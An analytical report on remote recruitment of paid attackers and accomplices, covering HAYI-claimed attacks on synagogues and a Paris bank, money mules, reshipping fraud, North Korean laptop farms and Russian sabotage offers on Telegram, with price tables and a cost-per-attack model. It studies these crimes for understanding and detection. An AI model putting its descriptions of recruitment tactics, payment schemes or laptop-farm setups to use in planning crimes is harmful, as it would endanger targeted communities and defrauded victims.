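On 9 March 2026, almost ten days into the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a new group appeared online and began claiming attacks in Europe. It called itself Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya (HAYI), the Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right. By the end of April it had claimed at least 17 attacks, 14 of them against Jewish people or institutions. These targets included synagogues, a school and the ambulances of Hatzola, a Jewish charity in London. RFE/RL's *What Is HAYI, The Shadowy Islamist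 Group Claiming Attacks Across Europe?* shows the ambulances burned out on 23 March. Other claimed attacks targeted Israeli diplomatic missions, financial institutions and Iranian dissident journalists.

Most of the attacks happened late at night, when the buildings were likely to be empty, and none of those claimed before 29 April injured anyone. British counter-terrorism officials thought the people they arrested had been attracted by what looked like quick, easy money.

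#### Rotterdam

The synagogue in Rotterdam, attacked on 13 March, was one of the first targets. At a hearing in June, four young men from the southern Dutch city of Tilburg admitted causing the explosion, according to Hart van Nederland's *Verdachten aanslag Rotterdam bekennen, maar wisten niet dat het om synagoge ging* (2026). Prosecutors said the four were to get €3,000, apparently in total. Two other suspects, accused of having a "facilitating and coordinating" role, have said nothing. All six are between 17 and 23.

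The four deny knowing that the building was a synagogue, and one said he did not know what a synagogue was. Drimble's *Jonge bommenleggers kregen 3000 euro voor aanslag synagoge* (2026) reports that prosecutors do not believe them and have pointed to messages the suspects sent about the target beforehand. The dispute matters because prosecutors regard the explosion as terrorism, arguing that it was meant to frighten Jewish people. The Leyton judge could find a terrorist connection for men who had known nothing of their client's purpose, but the Dutch court has yet to decide how much these four knew or how much that matters.

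The four young men were on their way to a second target but did not reach it, and they had no ideological motive, according to Drimble's *Voor 3.000 euro een synagoge opblazen* (2026). Pascoe's *Rotterdam synagogue attackers were “paid €3,000”, court is told* (2026) reports that the explosion did very little damage to the synagogue but alarmed Jewish people throughout the Netherlands. A client who wanted to cause fear could therefore do so with inexperienced attackers.

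#### Paris

Later in March, police on patrol outside the Paris offices of Bank of America caught a young man with an explosive device. He was about to light it, according to a police source cited in European Jewish Press' *France probes Paris bomb plot*. He said someone on Snapchat had offered him €600 for the job. Sebag and Che (2026) report that French prosecutors sought terrorism charges against an adult and three teenagers aged 16 and 17. All four deny any terrorist intent.

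HAYI had published a video on 23 March that named the bank's Paris headquarters. Prosecutors said the plot appeared to be HAYI's work, citing the video and the similarity to attacks in other countries, but stressed that they had not formally established the link, according to Reuters' *France suspects pro-Iranian group HAYI was behind foiled attack* (2026). A French minister went further, making "a very direct link" with the earlier attacks and calling the method identical. He said that Iranian services work through proxies, including criminals, but that investigators would have to determine whether they had done so here, according to The National's *Teenager hired on Snapchat arrested over Bank of America bomb plot* (2026).

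The video is better evidence of who is paying than the use of a hired teenager. Gangs, Russian handlers and anyone else with a Snapchat account can offer a teenager a few hundred euros, but far fewer people would have named that building a few days before somebody tried to attack it.

#### Who is behind the name

HAYI may be little more than a name used to claim attacks. It had no known members or leaders, and nobody had mentioned it before 9 March. Its early material misspelled the Arabic word for "Islamic", and its logo changed twice. Julian Lanchès, a researcher at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), doubts that HAYI is a real, structured organisation and considers Iran the most plausible state behind it (*Julian Lanchès on the Likely Role of Iranian Intelligence Behind Ashab al-Yamin*, ICCT, 2026). HAYI's videos and statements spread mainly through Telegram channels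 linked to Iraqi militias that Iran supports.

Such a name is useful to a sponsor whose recruits work for money, because someone else can add the political message later, much as Russian-language media did with the recordings of burning Polish depots.

It also makes the number of attacks uncertain. Iran-backed groups in Iraq have claimed attacks that never took place, and HAYI could also claim attacks that other people carried out. On 29 April it claimed the stabbing of two Jewish men in London, the first attack on its list to injure anyone. This time its video contained no footage from the attacker's side and relied mostly on security cameras and bystanders' phones. The group may have ordered the stabbing and failed to get footage, or it may have learned about the attack from the news.

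In May 2026 American prosecutors gave the most detailed account so far of who was in charge. They charged Mohammad al-Saadi, an Iranian-Iraqi national, with terrorism offences and alleged that he was an operative of both Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia, and Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The US Department of Justice says he was involved in nearly 20 attacks and attempts. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Mohammad Baqer al-Saadi*, the allegations cover at least 18 attacks in Europe (eight of them in Britain) and two in Canada, all in HAYI's name. The FBI regards HAYI as a front for Kata'ib Hezbollah.

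Part of this evidence comes from al-Saadi's recorded conversations. He allegedly tried to pay an undercover FBI agent, whom he believed to be a Mexican cartel member, to bomb or burn a synagogue in New York and two other places in the United States. Al-Saadi repeatedly mentioned HAYI's attacks in Europe, and also mentioned a shooting at the US consulate in Toronto that nobody had publicly linked to the group. Someone trying to hire a cartel has a reason to exaggerate his record, so he may have credited HAYI with too much. But if the recordings are as prosecutors describe them, they link the campaign to a particular person in an Iran-backed militia, a link that could not be drawn from the style of the attacks. No court has yet tested the case, and the charges alone do not establish that officials in Tehran chose the targets.

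The approach to the cartel also shows a weakness in hiring through criminal markets. A foreign buyer who doesn't know the local underworld has to trust whoever makes the introduction. Al-Saadi apparently wanted a gang's weapons and experience, but he had no reliable way to check that he was dealing with a real gang.

### Payment and age

The sums in these cases range from €600 for the Paris bank to €25,000 for the killing in Britain. A former Russian intelligence colonel allegedly offered a similar amount, $25,000, for a murder in Lithuania, so gangs do not obviously pay less than states for killings. Arson and small explosions pay far less, probably because more people are willing to carry them out.

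Fiennes suggests that recruiters may look for young people deliberately, because they are easy to reach on Snapchat and Telegram, respond to quick cash and take more risks. But minors are also common in terrorism cases where nobody was hired. In 2023 people under 18 made up nearly a fifth of those arrested for terrorism offences in Britain, four times the proportion ten years earlier. Teenagers who talk to friends and send selfies may also be easier to catch than adults, which would make teenagers look more common among hired attackers than they are.

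### Failed attacks and wrong victims

Europol counts arrests, so its figures cannot show what share of the attacks ordered online fail, but some do. Police stopped Natland hours before the planned killing and the Paris suspect moments before the planned explosion. Many of the attacks HAYI claimed were amateurish or abortive, according to Fiennes.

Recruits who withdraw are harder to find, since police rarely learn of someone who ignores a message or keeps the travel money. Natland's story about shooting himself in the foot is a reason to be cautious about the cases they do learn of. A person caught with a weapon has an incentive to say that he was about to back out, and courts have to decide from his messages whether to believe him.

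The worst known mistake happened in Stockholm in March 2025. Rio, a 16-year-old, had just left a gym with friends when a hooded stranger came up behind them, shot him dead and wounded another boy in the thigh. The gunman was also a teenage boy, and had been recruited to kill. *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectives told Rio's mother her son was in the wrong place at the wrong time.

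A hired attacker usually has no reason to know the victim and may have only a photograph or a location to identify them by. An arsonist can confirm the address with his handler first, as Lavrynovych did, but an attacker who must pick one person out of a group at night has a few seconds to do it, without the handler's help.

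## Money mules, parcel forwarders and laptop hosts

Few people will shoot a stranger for money, but many more will receive a bank transfer, repack a parcel or keep somebody else's computer running at home. Fraudsters were hiring people online for such jobs long before Russia began hiring arsonists. The work often looks like an ordinary part-time job, and banks, police and researchers can count thousands of people doing it.

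### Money mules

Fraudsters who trick someone into sending money need an account to receive it. Their own accounts would lead the police to them, so they use one in the name of a mule, who passes the money on by bank transfer, in cash or as cryptocurrency, usually keeping a share. Money sometimes stays in the account for no more than 15 minutes, according to RUSI. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* summarises RUSI research that found more than half of the money was gone within an hour.

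The Leyton arsonists had to trust their employer to pay them. A money mule, however, already holds the money and can take the agreed share before sending on the rest, so the fraudster has to trust the mule not to steal it. Moving the money quickly gives the bank less time to freeze it and the mule less time to think about keeping it.

Recruiters look for mules through job adverts and social media posts that promise quick money. Some describe the work as handling payments for a foreign company, while others openly offer to rent an account. Eurojust (2025) reports that one Romanian group recruited hundreds of mules to launder money from a fraud based mainly on fake business emails. The group made an estimated profit of at least €3 million.

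Police forces and banks have run the European Money Mule Action, a joint operation against mules, since 2016. The figures below come from the European Banking Federation (2021) and two of its later statements, *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
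|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

In 2023 investigators found about 23 mules for every recruiter, but Europol's task force on hired violence arrested more recruiters than attackers in its first six months. One recruiter can supply many mules, which explains part of the difference. Mules are also easy to find because stolen money has passed through accounts in their own names, whereas a recruiter may never handle the money.

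These totals don't show how many mules knew what they were doing, because they combine people who rented out their accounts with people who thought they had found a job. Arrest figures aren't a reliable guide either. Arrests were equal to about 10 per cent of the mules identified in 2021, 28 per cent in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. The share of mules who knew is unlikely to have almost trebled and then fallen back within two years, so the changes probably have more to do with which cases the police in each country chose to pursue.

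In Britain, Cifas, a fraud prevention service with nearly 800 member organisations, recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to money mules in the first half of 2026, 69 per cent more than a year earlier (*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026). People under 30 accounted for 57 per cent of the cases and people under 21 for 17 per cent.

The increase may be smaller than it looks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of it to better detection and to a category that Cifas introduced in 2025 for reporting mules. Cifas recorded over 22,000 cases in that category that year. If the counts are comparable, roughly 7,700 came in the first half of the year and more than 14,000 in the second, so the number of cases may not have risen since late 2025.

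### Parcel forwarders

Reshipping fraud moves goods instead of money. A criminal uses a stolen card to buy a phone or a camera from an American online shop. Many shops refuse to send goods to countries where fraud is common, so the criminal has the order delivered to someone in the United States, who repacks it and posts it abroad for the criminal to sell. The forwarder has usually answered an advert for work at home and believes the employer is a delivery company.

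The most detailed account of this trade, *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015), is now more than ten years old. It analyses records from seven reshipping websites that operated at various times between 2010 and 2015. The researchers obtained the data while working closely with the FBI and American postal investigators, and one of the team was an FBI agent. The records included delivery logs, scanned identity documents and messages between the forwarders and the people running the sites.

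Each site rented out forwarders, known in the trade as "drops". The operator advertised the jobs and recruited the forwarders. Other criminals, called "stuffers", bought the goods and paid the operator to have them forwarded. One site charged up to half the value of an item, while another charged a flat $50 to $70 per parcel. Separating recruiter from client allowed one forwarder to work for several criminals without knowing that any of them existed. Europol later described the same separation in the market for hired violence.

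The operators checked recruits more carefully than the Russian handlers on Telegram do. Applicants had to upload documents such as a passport, a driving licence or employment records. If a forwarder kept the goods, the operator could pass these details to the stuffer, who could then trace the forwarder or open bank accounts in their name. Some sites also made forwarders photograph the contents of each parcel. If a forwarder with no record of problems stole something, the operator might pay the stuffer up to 15 per cent of its value or forward the next parcel free. The operator gave no compensation if the authorities intercepted a parcel, which the rules counted among "acts of God".

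The forwarders had no such protection. At the site where Hao and colleagues could follow individuals most closely, forwarders stopped receiving work after about 30 days, shortly before or around their first payday. One forwarder asked on day 2 when the first cheque would arrive, and asked again on day 30. The operator promised payment by the end of Monday. When the forwarder asked again on day 35, the operator said to send all the remaining parcels first. The forwarder asked again the next day and got no answer.

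Hao and colleagues found several similar complaints and no message proving that anybody had been paid. They do not say how many forwarders went unpaid, and messages survived from only three of the seven sites. But it is hard to believe that the operator of one of these sites ever meant to pay the promised wages. The site offered $2,500 a month, and an average forwarder there handled five parcels, each worth about $940 by the study's estimates. Even if the operator had charged the top rate of 50 per cent on all five, the forwarder would have earned the operator only about $2,350.

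Because operators did not pay forwarders, they could also offer high wages at little cost, which attracted replacements. The largest site used 881 forwarders to move 5,996 parcels in nine months, about seven each. Forwarders could have worked for much longer, since the job was the same every day and most seem to have thought it was legal. The operator dropped them because recruiting a replacement cost less than a month's pay.

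The study's best-known figure, that the trade was worth $1.8 billion a year, is much less certain than these details. Hao and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. An ecologist catches, marks and releases some animals, then catches a second group and counts how many have marks. Hao and colleagues compared two groups of cardholders whose cards criminals had used through two sites during the same seven months. One site had 761 victims, the other had 3,569, and three people appeared on both lists. If both sites drew at random from the same population of victims, that population would be 761 × 3,569 ÷ 3, or about 905,000 people in seven months and 1.55 million in a year. Hao and colleagues multiplied the annual figure by an average loss of $1,157 to get $1.8 billion.

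With only three matches, one more or one fewer would change the estimate a lot. Two matches would have given $2.7 billion, and four would have given $1.3 billion. The assumption of random selection is also doubtful. If the two sites' customers got their stolen cards from different sources, fewer names would match and the estimate would be too high.

There is less evidence about the years since. The consumer site Fraud.org's undated *Job-seekers, beware reshipment work scams* describes the same method and says complaints about it arrive regularly. Forwarding also continues as part of other operations. Some of the couriers in the 2024 parcel plot say they believed they were only passing on massage pillows, and North Korea pays Americans to mail packages and do other small jobs.

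### Christina Chapman and the North Korean workers

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing its programmers in remote jobs at Western companies, where an individual can earn up to $300,000 a year. International sanctions restrict the country's trade, and American companies cannot knowingly hire these workers, so the workers apply under stolen or borrowed American identities. A company normally posts a laptop to a new employee's home and expects the employee to use it there. The worker may be in China, and so needs someone in the United States to receive the laptop and keep it connected so the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a home with several of these machines a "laptop farm".

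In March 2020, someone contacted Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, on LinkedIn, according to PC Gamer. Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025) reported that the stranger asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. Over the next three years, she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. The workers used the identities of 68 Americans. They also applied for jobs at two US government agencies but generally failed to get them.

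Chapman acted as a laptop host, a parcel forwarder and a money mule. Investigators searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, which she had labelled with notes showing the company and false identity linked to each. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), workers' wages went into her bank accounts, and she forged payroll cheques and transferred money overseas.

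The scheme brought in more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, identity theft and money laundering conspiracy, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to give up about $285,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850.

Her lawyers said that she did not at first understand how serious the work was or that it was illegal, and that once she did, she carried on to help pay for her dying mother's kidney cancer treatment. Chapman also claimed not to know that a country under sanctions was involved, according to Fortune (2025). Both claims could be true. An offer to represent a foreign company is not obviously criminal, and nothing about a laptop shows that the person using it is North Korean. However, nobody could mistake forging payroll cheques in other people's names for ordinary office work.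 Chapman may have been an unwitting helper in 2020, but by her own lawyers' account she continued after learning that the work was illegal.

The people whose identities the workers used suffered too. Some received tax demands for income they had never earned, and one was refused unemployment benefit because records showed them as employed.

### Other hosts and the people who managed them

American prosecutors have since brought many similar cases. In June 2025 they announced operations in 16 states, in which investigators seized about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts, according to the Justice Department. In the spring of 2026 two more hosts were sentenced to 18 months each. They were the seventh and eighth hosts sentenced in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

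Another defendant, Alexander Travis, was a serving soldier when he let the workers use his identity. When he and two other men in the same case pleaded guilty in November 2025, the Justice Department said Travis had received at least $51,397 and the other two had received $3,450 and $4,500. Their employers had paid about $1.28 million in salaries. A federal judge later sentenced Travis to 12 months in prison, according to the Justice Department.

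In September 2026, investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices, as Greig reported in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026). Around the same time, prosecutors charged Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo with hosting laptops between 2019 and 2026 and helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million. The charges have not been tested in court, and the Justice Department has not said whether they are connected to the Texas searches.

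Some of these schemes had intermediaries who managed several hosts. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian from Kyiv, sold stolen American identities and received five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. He handled as many as 871 identities and helped run at least three laptop farms in the United States. In the autumn of 2023, a customer who was unhappy with his farm in Virginia told him to send a computer to Chapman's house instead, the Justice Department reported. The workers could therefore compare hosts and switch to a better one. Investigators searched Chapman's house that October.

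The scheme run by Kejia Wang, an American from New Jersey, depended less on strangers and, like the parcel plot, involved help from an old acquaintance. Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss it with people there, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He then supervised at least five hosts in the United States, who together kept hundreds of computers in their homes. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the operation reached more than 100 companies, and one overseas worker took restricted technical data from a defence contractor.

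Recruiters also look for people who will ask few questions. They search Reddit forums where people advertise for casual work, according to a blog post by the data security company Rubrik (2026). The post describes a young American called Lexi who hosted laptops for months without knowing that they were for North Koreans. She found out only when a journalist came to her door, and she reported herself to the FBI that night.

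According to an FBI advisory from October 2026 that Greig describes, the workers usually claim to be from China or elsewhere in East Asia and to need a temporary presence in the United States, or to be eastern Europeans who fled the war in Ukraine. By admitting that they are misleading an employer about where they live, the workers hide a larger deception. A host who knows about the false location can still feel that they are helping a refugee keep a job.

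### Why laptop hosts last longer than arsonists

| Host | Period | Host's pay | What the scheme brought in | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 2020 to October 2023 | $176,850 (court judgment) | More than $17 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | Nearly $700,000, shared with four others | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
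| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | $89,000 | More than $943,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | $15,100 | More than $250,000 | 18 months |

Roman Lavrynovych set three fires in five days, and police arrested him the day after the last one. Prince hosted laptops for about four years. A fire quickly brings the police, but a laptop in a spare room attracts no attention, and the company that owns it may be satisfied with the work. The host can do the same thing the next day without noticeably more risk. Prosecuted cases may understate how long hosts last, because they leave out hosts investigators have not found.

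The North Koreans also paid their hosts, unlike the people who hired the London arsonists. Knoot received about $1,200 a month and Prince about $1,750. The money came out of the workers' monthly salaries from American companies, so they did not need to find it in advance. They also had a good reason to keep the host happy, because they would lose their jobs if the host disconnected the laptops. Both sides hoped to go on doing business, and they generally seem to have behaved better as a result. The parcel forwarders were easier to replace, and their employers cheated them.

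Laptop hosts need to provide little proof that they have done their job, because the remote worker can tell at once whether the setup works by trying to log in. El Money, by contrast, had to wait for newspapers to confirm Lavrynovych's fires.

The principal also doesn't have to persuade the host to commit steadily worse crimes, as Andriy did with his recruits in Poland, because a host becomes more useful by taking more laptops. Chapman did go on to forge cheques, but even without that, hosting 90 computers instead of one would have made her far more valuable.

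A good laptop host is much less disposable than an arsonist. When investigators searched Chapman's house, they cut off dozens of workers at once. A host with that many machines could also refuse to return them or demand more money. The North Koreans have sometimes responded with threats. According to the FBI advisory, they have hired people in the United States to intimidate hosts at their homes, which lets them put physical pressure on a host without leaving Asia.

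The jobs have become more varied as employers have grown more careful. North Korean workers now pay Americans to attend interviews, appear on camera, give fingerprints or take drug tests in their place. Others receive a fee for letting the workers use their bank accounts, according to a July 2026 advisory on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Some workers also hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the programming for a fraction of the salary.

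### An Uber driver in Ohio

Fraudsters can also use drivers whom ride-hailing and delivery companies have already recruited. These companies have drivers in most American towns, and anyone with an account can send one to an address. The company checks the drivers, tracks their location and pays them, whereas a handler on Telegram has to manage all of this with promises and photographs. The driver also needs no cover story, because collecting packages is part of the job.

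On 25 March 2024 a man posing as a lawyer phoned William Brock, who was 81 and lived in South Charleston, Ohio, and demanded $12,000 in cash, supposedly to get a relative out of jail. The same fraudster sent Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, to Brock's house to collect a package, according to investigators quoted by The Independent. WOSU's *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver* (2026) reported that she knew nothing about the calls to Brock. Brock assumed she was working with the caller, held her at gunpoint and shot her six times.

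Fortune (2024) reported that Uber helped the investigators and banned the account that had sent Toland-Hall. Brock claimed self-defence at his trial in January 2026, but she had posed no threat to him, according to Law & Crime. The jury took less than two hours to convict him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping. A judge sentenced him to 21 years to life in prison, according to Atlanta Black Star.

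Unlike a money mule, who never has to meet the person whose money arrives in the account, Toland-Hall had to go to the door of the victim, Brock, when he had begun to suspect a fraud and had nobody else to blame. Her ignorance made her useful to the caller, but it also left her unaware of the danger and unable to tell Brock who had really sent her.

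## How often remote recruitment works, what it costs and how it is detected

Money mules and laptop hosts leave bank and employment records, so police can count them in the hundreds or thousands. Saboteurs leave far fewer traces, and the best-known cases are a poor sample because they are the ones that reached court or a newspaper. Several research groups have tried to count Russian operations in Europe more systematically. Their figures show who takes the jobs and how the campaign has changed, but not how often approaching a stranger leads to a successful attack.

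### What the datasets count

ICCT and GLOBSEC, a central European think tank, built one of the most detailed public datasets of Russian sabotage and attempted attacks in Europe. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that the first version listed 110 cases between January 2022 and July 2025. Recruits carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled the other 21. The total had reached 151 by February 2026. ICCT adds a case only when it can confidently attribute the attack to the Kremlin.

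*Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*, by the Associated Press (AP), uses a looser rule and counts any incident that Western officials link to Russia, its proxies or Belarus, including cyberattacks. The AP's total rose from 59 in March 2025 to 145 that December. A Leiden University study, *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026), counts people instead of incidents. Its sample has 145 recruits, and the match with the AP's total is a coincidence.

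The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, found that sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). The largest number comes from Germany, whose security agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025. That figure includes repeated sightings of unidentified drones, The Moscow Times (2026) reported, and the authorities rarely identify a perpetrator.

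| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT and GLOBSEC, first report | January 2022 to July 2025 | Attacks and attempts by people linked to Russia | 110 incidents, 131 people |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC, update | February 2022 to February 2026 | Cases confidently attributed to Moscow | 151 incidents, 172 people |
| Associated Press | February 2022 to December 2025 | Incidents that Western officials link to Russia or Belarus | 145 incidents |
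| Leiden University | 2022 to 2025 | Low-level recruits | 145 people |
| IISS | Year to September 2026 | Arson and explosives only | 14 arson attacks, 11 explosives incidents |
| German authorities | 2025 | Suspected sabotage attempts | 320 reports |

The German total for one year is more than twice ICCT's total for all of Europe over four years, which shows how much totals depend on whether they include suspected cases. Growth rates also vary. In the same week of November 2026, The Insider reported the 16 per cent rise and *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reported a 62 per cent rise in "hybrid attacks", a broader category, citing the risk firm Dragonfly.

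Three counts rose sharply in 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found 12 cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2023 and 34 in 2024, according to RUSI. IISS found that sabotage operations almost quadrupled, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026). The AP's count of arson and explosives plots rose from one to 26.

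### Why these counts give no success rate

Of the 110 known plots, 89 went ahead, or about four in five. That share covers only known plots, and ICCT and GLOBSEC warn that the real number of foiled plots is probably much higher, because intelligence services do not always disclose them. If there were 69 undisclosed cases, foiled plots would outnumber completed ones. In February 2026, the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva summarised a *Financial Times* report that foiled plots already outnumbered completed ones. Neither count includes recruits who turned back on the way or the many people who read an offer and closed the chat.

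Completed attacks are missing from the data too. Polish investigators took a year to confirm that the fire at the store in Łódź was sabotage. In Latvia, a group allegedly burned the premises of a company working on a defence project in autumn 2023. Police did not detain three of the suspects until spring 2025, and the fourth was already in prison for an unrelated crime.

These delays distort the trend as well as the total, because the count for the most recent months will nearly always be too low. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its update, 29 dated from before the summer of 2025, including 20 from 2024.

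An attack can also go ahead without achieving anything. Eurojust called the second attempt in Šiauliai successful, although the equipment did not burn. Most datasets weight a slogan on a wall the same as the destruction of a shopping centre. To calculate a success rate, a researcher would need the principal's records of whom it approached, what it asked them to do and what it hoped to achieve.

### Who takes the jobs

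The datasets are more useful for describing the recruits. ICCT found that most were outsiders who acted for money, and that about half had travelled to the country they attacked. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that money was the main motive in about 95 per cent of recruitment cases in Poland.

About a quarter of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's dataset had criminal records, for offences ranging from petty crime to murder. That share barely changed between the dataset's two versions. Handlers sometimes found people in prison or soon after their release. The AP reported that the man who set fire to Latvia's Museum of the Occupation had left prison the month before. ICCT also counted 12 people from football-hooligan groups, whom handlers often used for assaults, and 10 with links to far-right extremism.

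Only 11 of the 172 (about 6 per cent) were under 18, whereas Ukraine's security service says minors make up about a quarter of the people Russia recruits there. The gap may reflect different recruitment methods, but the kinds of source also differ. ICCT relies on public cases in the rest of Europe, and many countries restrict what officials can publish about children.

ICCT identifies a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 people. All but one knew that they were working for Russian intelligence, and they often received several thousand euros, while most travelling recruits got a few hundred. ICCT suggests that they earned more because they were willing to attempt more sophisticated attacks. Its examples include Dylan Earl, the organiser of the Leyton fire, but the judge thought he was driven by greed and perhaps by role play. People who read a recruit's messages can therefore disagree about whether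 he is a believer.

### Whether recruits work alone and only once

Disposable agents often work with others, and many take part in more than one operation. About 90 per cent of the people in ICCT's dataset acted with at least one other person. In the Leiden sample, more than a third took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries. Shields, in *Russia’s “Disposable” Agents*, puts the share who took part in more than one operation at nearly 40 per cent. These figures contradict much of the popular image of a loner who does one job and is then abandoned. Euronews, for example, wrote in October 2025 that the people who hire such agents "discard" them and rarely use them again.

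The 90 per cent figure is a share of people, not of attacks, so it exaggerates how rare lone attacks are. Suppose there are ten attacks, five by different lone attackers and five by separate groups of nine. Half the attacks involve only one person, but 45 of the 50 attackers, or 90 per cent, acted with others. Groups are also easier to find, since one arrest can lead to the other members.

The evidence on reuse may be skewed in both directions. Someone who carries out four operations has four chances to leave a fingerprint or appear on camera, so repeat recruits will be overrepresented among those investigators identify. But police also arrest some recruits after a first job, which can make reuse look rarer than handlers intended. Even so, a third is too large a share to dismiss as exceptions. Many recruits do only one job, but handlers often go back to those who are still free and have proved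 capable.

### Reporters who answered the adverts

Court records leave out people who talk to a recruiter and go no further. Undercover reporters have described what recruiters offer, but not how many people accept.

In July 2024 journalists from several European news organisations invented a persona named Valeri, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian and part-time land surveyor who wanted extra income. *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), published by OCCRP, an international network of investigative reporters, describes his conversation with Privet Bot, the account that had directed Earl and was still hiring three months after Earl's arrest.

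The recruiter asked for Valeri's personal details, proof of identity and military experience, and asked whether he had ever killed anyone. When he learned that Valeri was alone, the recruiter replied, "Too bad you're just one." He offered $10,000 for burning a tank or armoured vehicle, and the same for a murder. He would not give Valeri an address and told him to suggest targets. First he wanted a video of Valeri practising. The reporters showed the conversation to officials from five security agencies in four countries, and those from four of the agencies said it closely resembled cases they knew.

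Remote recruitment had grown by 2026. Vot Tak, a Polish-based news site, found more than 20 million job adverts on Telegram since the start of that year that concealed offers of sabotage, mostly in Ukraine. LRT English's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026) is a shortened version of the investigation. In autumn 2025, only one of the four recruiters who talked to Vot Tak's reporter would pay for attacks outside Ukraine, but by May 2026 a standard price list mentioned operations in Europe. Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026) also includes offers that the reporters received in Poland.

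| Task | Place | Sum offered |
|---|---|---|
| Filming drones supposedly launched at Russia | Lithuania | $500 |
| Burning an army recruitment vehicle | Ukraine | $1,000 |
| Burning a luxury car with Ukrainian number plates | Lithuania | $1,000 |
| Burning a NATO vehicle | Lithuania | $1,500 |
| Burning a Ukrainian community group's office | Latvia | $3,000 |
| Scouting and then burning a building linked to aid for Ukraine | Poland | $3,000 |
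| Attacking a police building | Ukraine | $7,000 |
| Burning a tank, or murder | Estonia | $10,000 |

Recruits often receive less than they are promised. Earl said he got €5,000 for the Leyton warehouse, half of what Privet Bot later offered Valeri for a single vehicle. The Ukrainian teenager who burned the IKEA store in Vilnius received a used car instead of the €10,000 he had been promised, according to RUSI. The reporters stopped before committing any crime, so they could not find out whether the handlers would have paid.

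The recruiter who made the offers for Lithuania called himself Sasha and said he lived in Ukraine. He told the reporter in his first message that the work was illegal. This screens out people who want legal work before he spends much time on them, but it also gives them something to report. He seems to have been an employee himself, since he consulted a "senior boss" before making offers and complained, "If someone screws something up, I'm the one who gets chewed out."

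Ukrainian courts convicted 47 people of sabotage or terrorism in the first five months of 2026, and in 33 of those cases the recruiting took place on Telegram. Dividing these convictions by the 20 million adverts would not give a reliable success rate, because far fewer people read an advert than there were posts. About 10,000 nearly identical adverts, all naming the same contact, appeared on 12 May alone. Many of the convictions also concern crimes from earlier years. Ukraine's security service told Vot Tak that it had documented more than 1,400 crimes allegedly committed for Russia since 2023, around 800 of them in 2025.

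### What a successful attack might cost

Indrek Kannik, who heads the Estonian think tank ICDS, told OCCRP that mass recruitment through social media was "trash fishing", with a very low success rate and minimal costs.

Suppose that an approach is a conversation with one person who has answered an advert, and that it costs the principal k. The person accepts the job with probability a. Someone who accepts goes on to make an attempt with probability b, and an attempt succeeds with probability c. Out of N approaches, an average of N × a × b × c end in success. The principal spends N × k on conversations and pays a fee, w, for each success. Dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives:

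cost per success = k/(abc) + w

If each approach leads to a report to the police with probability d, the principal should also expect d/(abc) reports for every success.

Sasha's complaints allow a rough guess at k. He claimed to earn $15,000 a month and to receive 100 to 150 messages a day, which comes to about $4 a message. If a typical conversation takes ten messages, an approach costs about $40. The other numbers below are illustrative, including d, which is set at 3 per cent throughout.

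| Situation | a | b | c | Fee (w) | Approaches per success | Cost per success | Reports per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, easy arson | 5% | 50% | 40% | $1,500 | 100 | $5,500 | 3 |
| The same, after warnings halve acceptance | 2.5% | 50% | 40% | $1,500 | 200 | $9,500 | 6 |
| Stranger, difficult attack | 5% | 50% | 4% | $10,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 | 30 |
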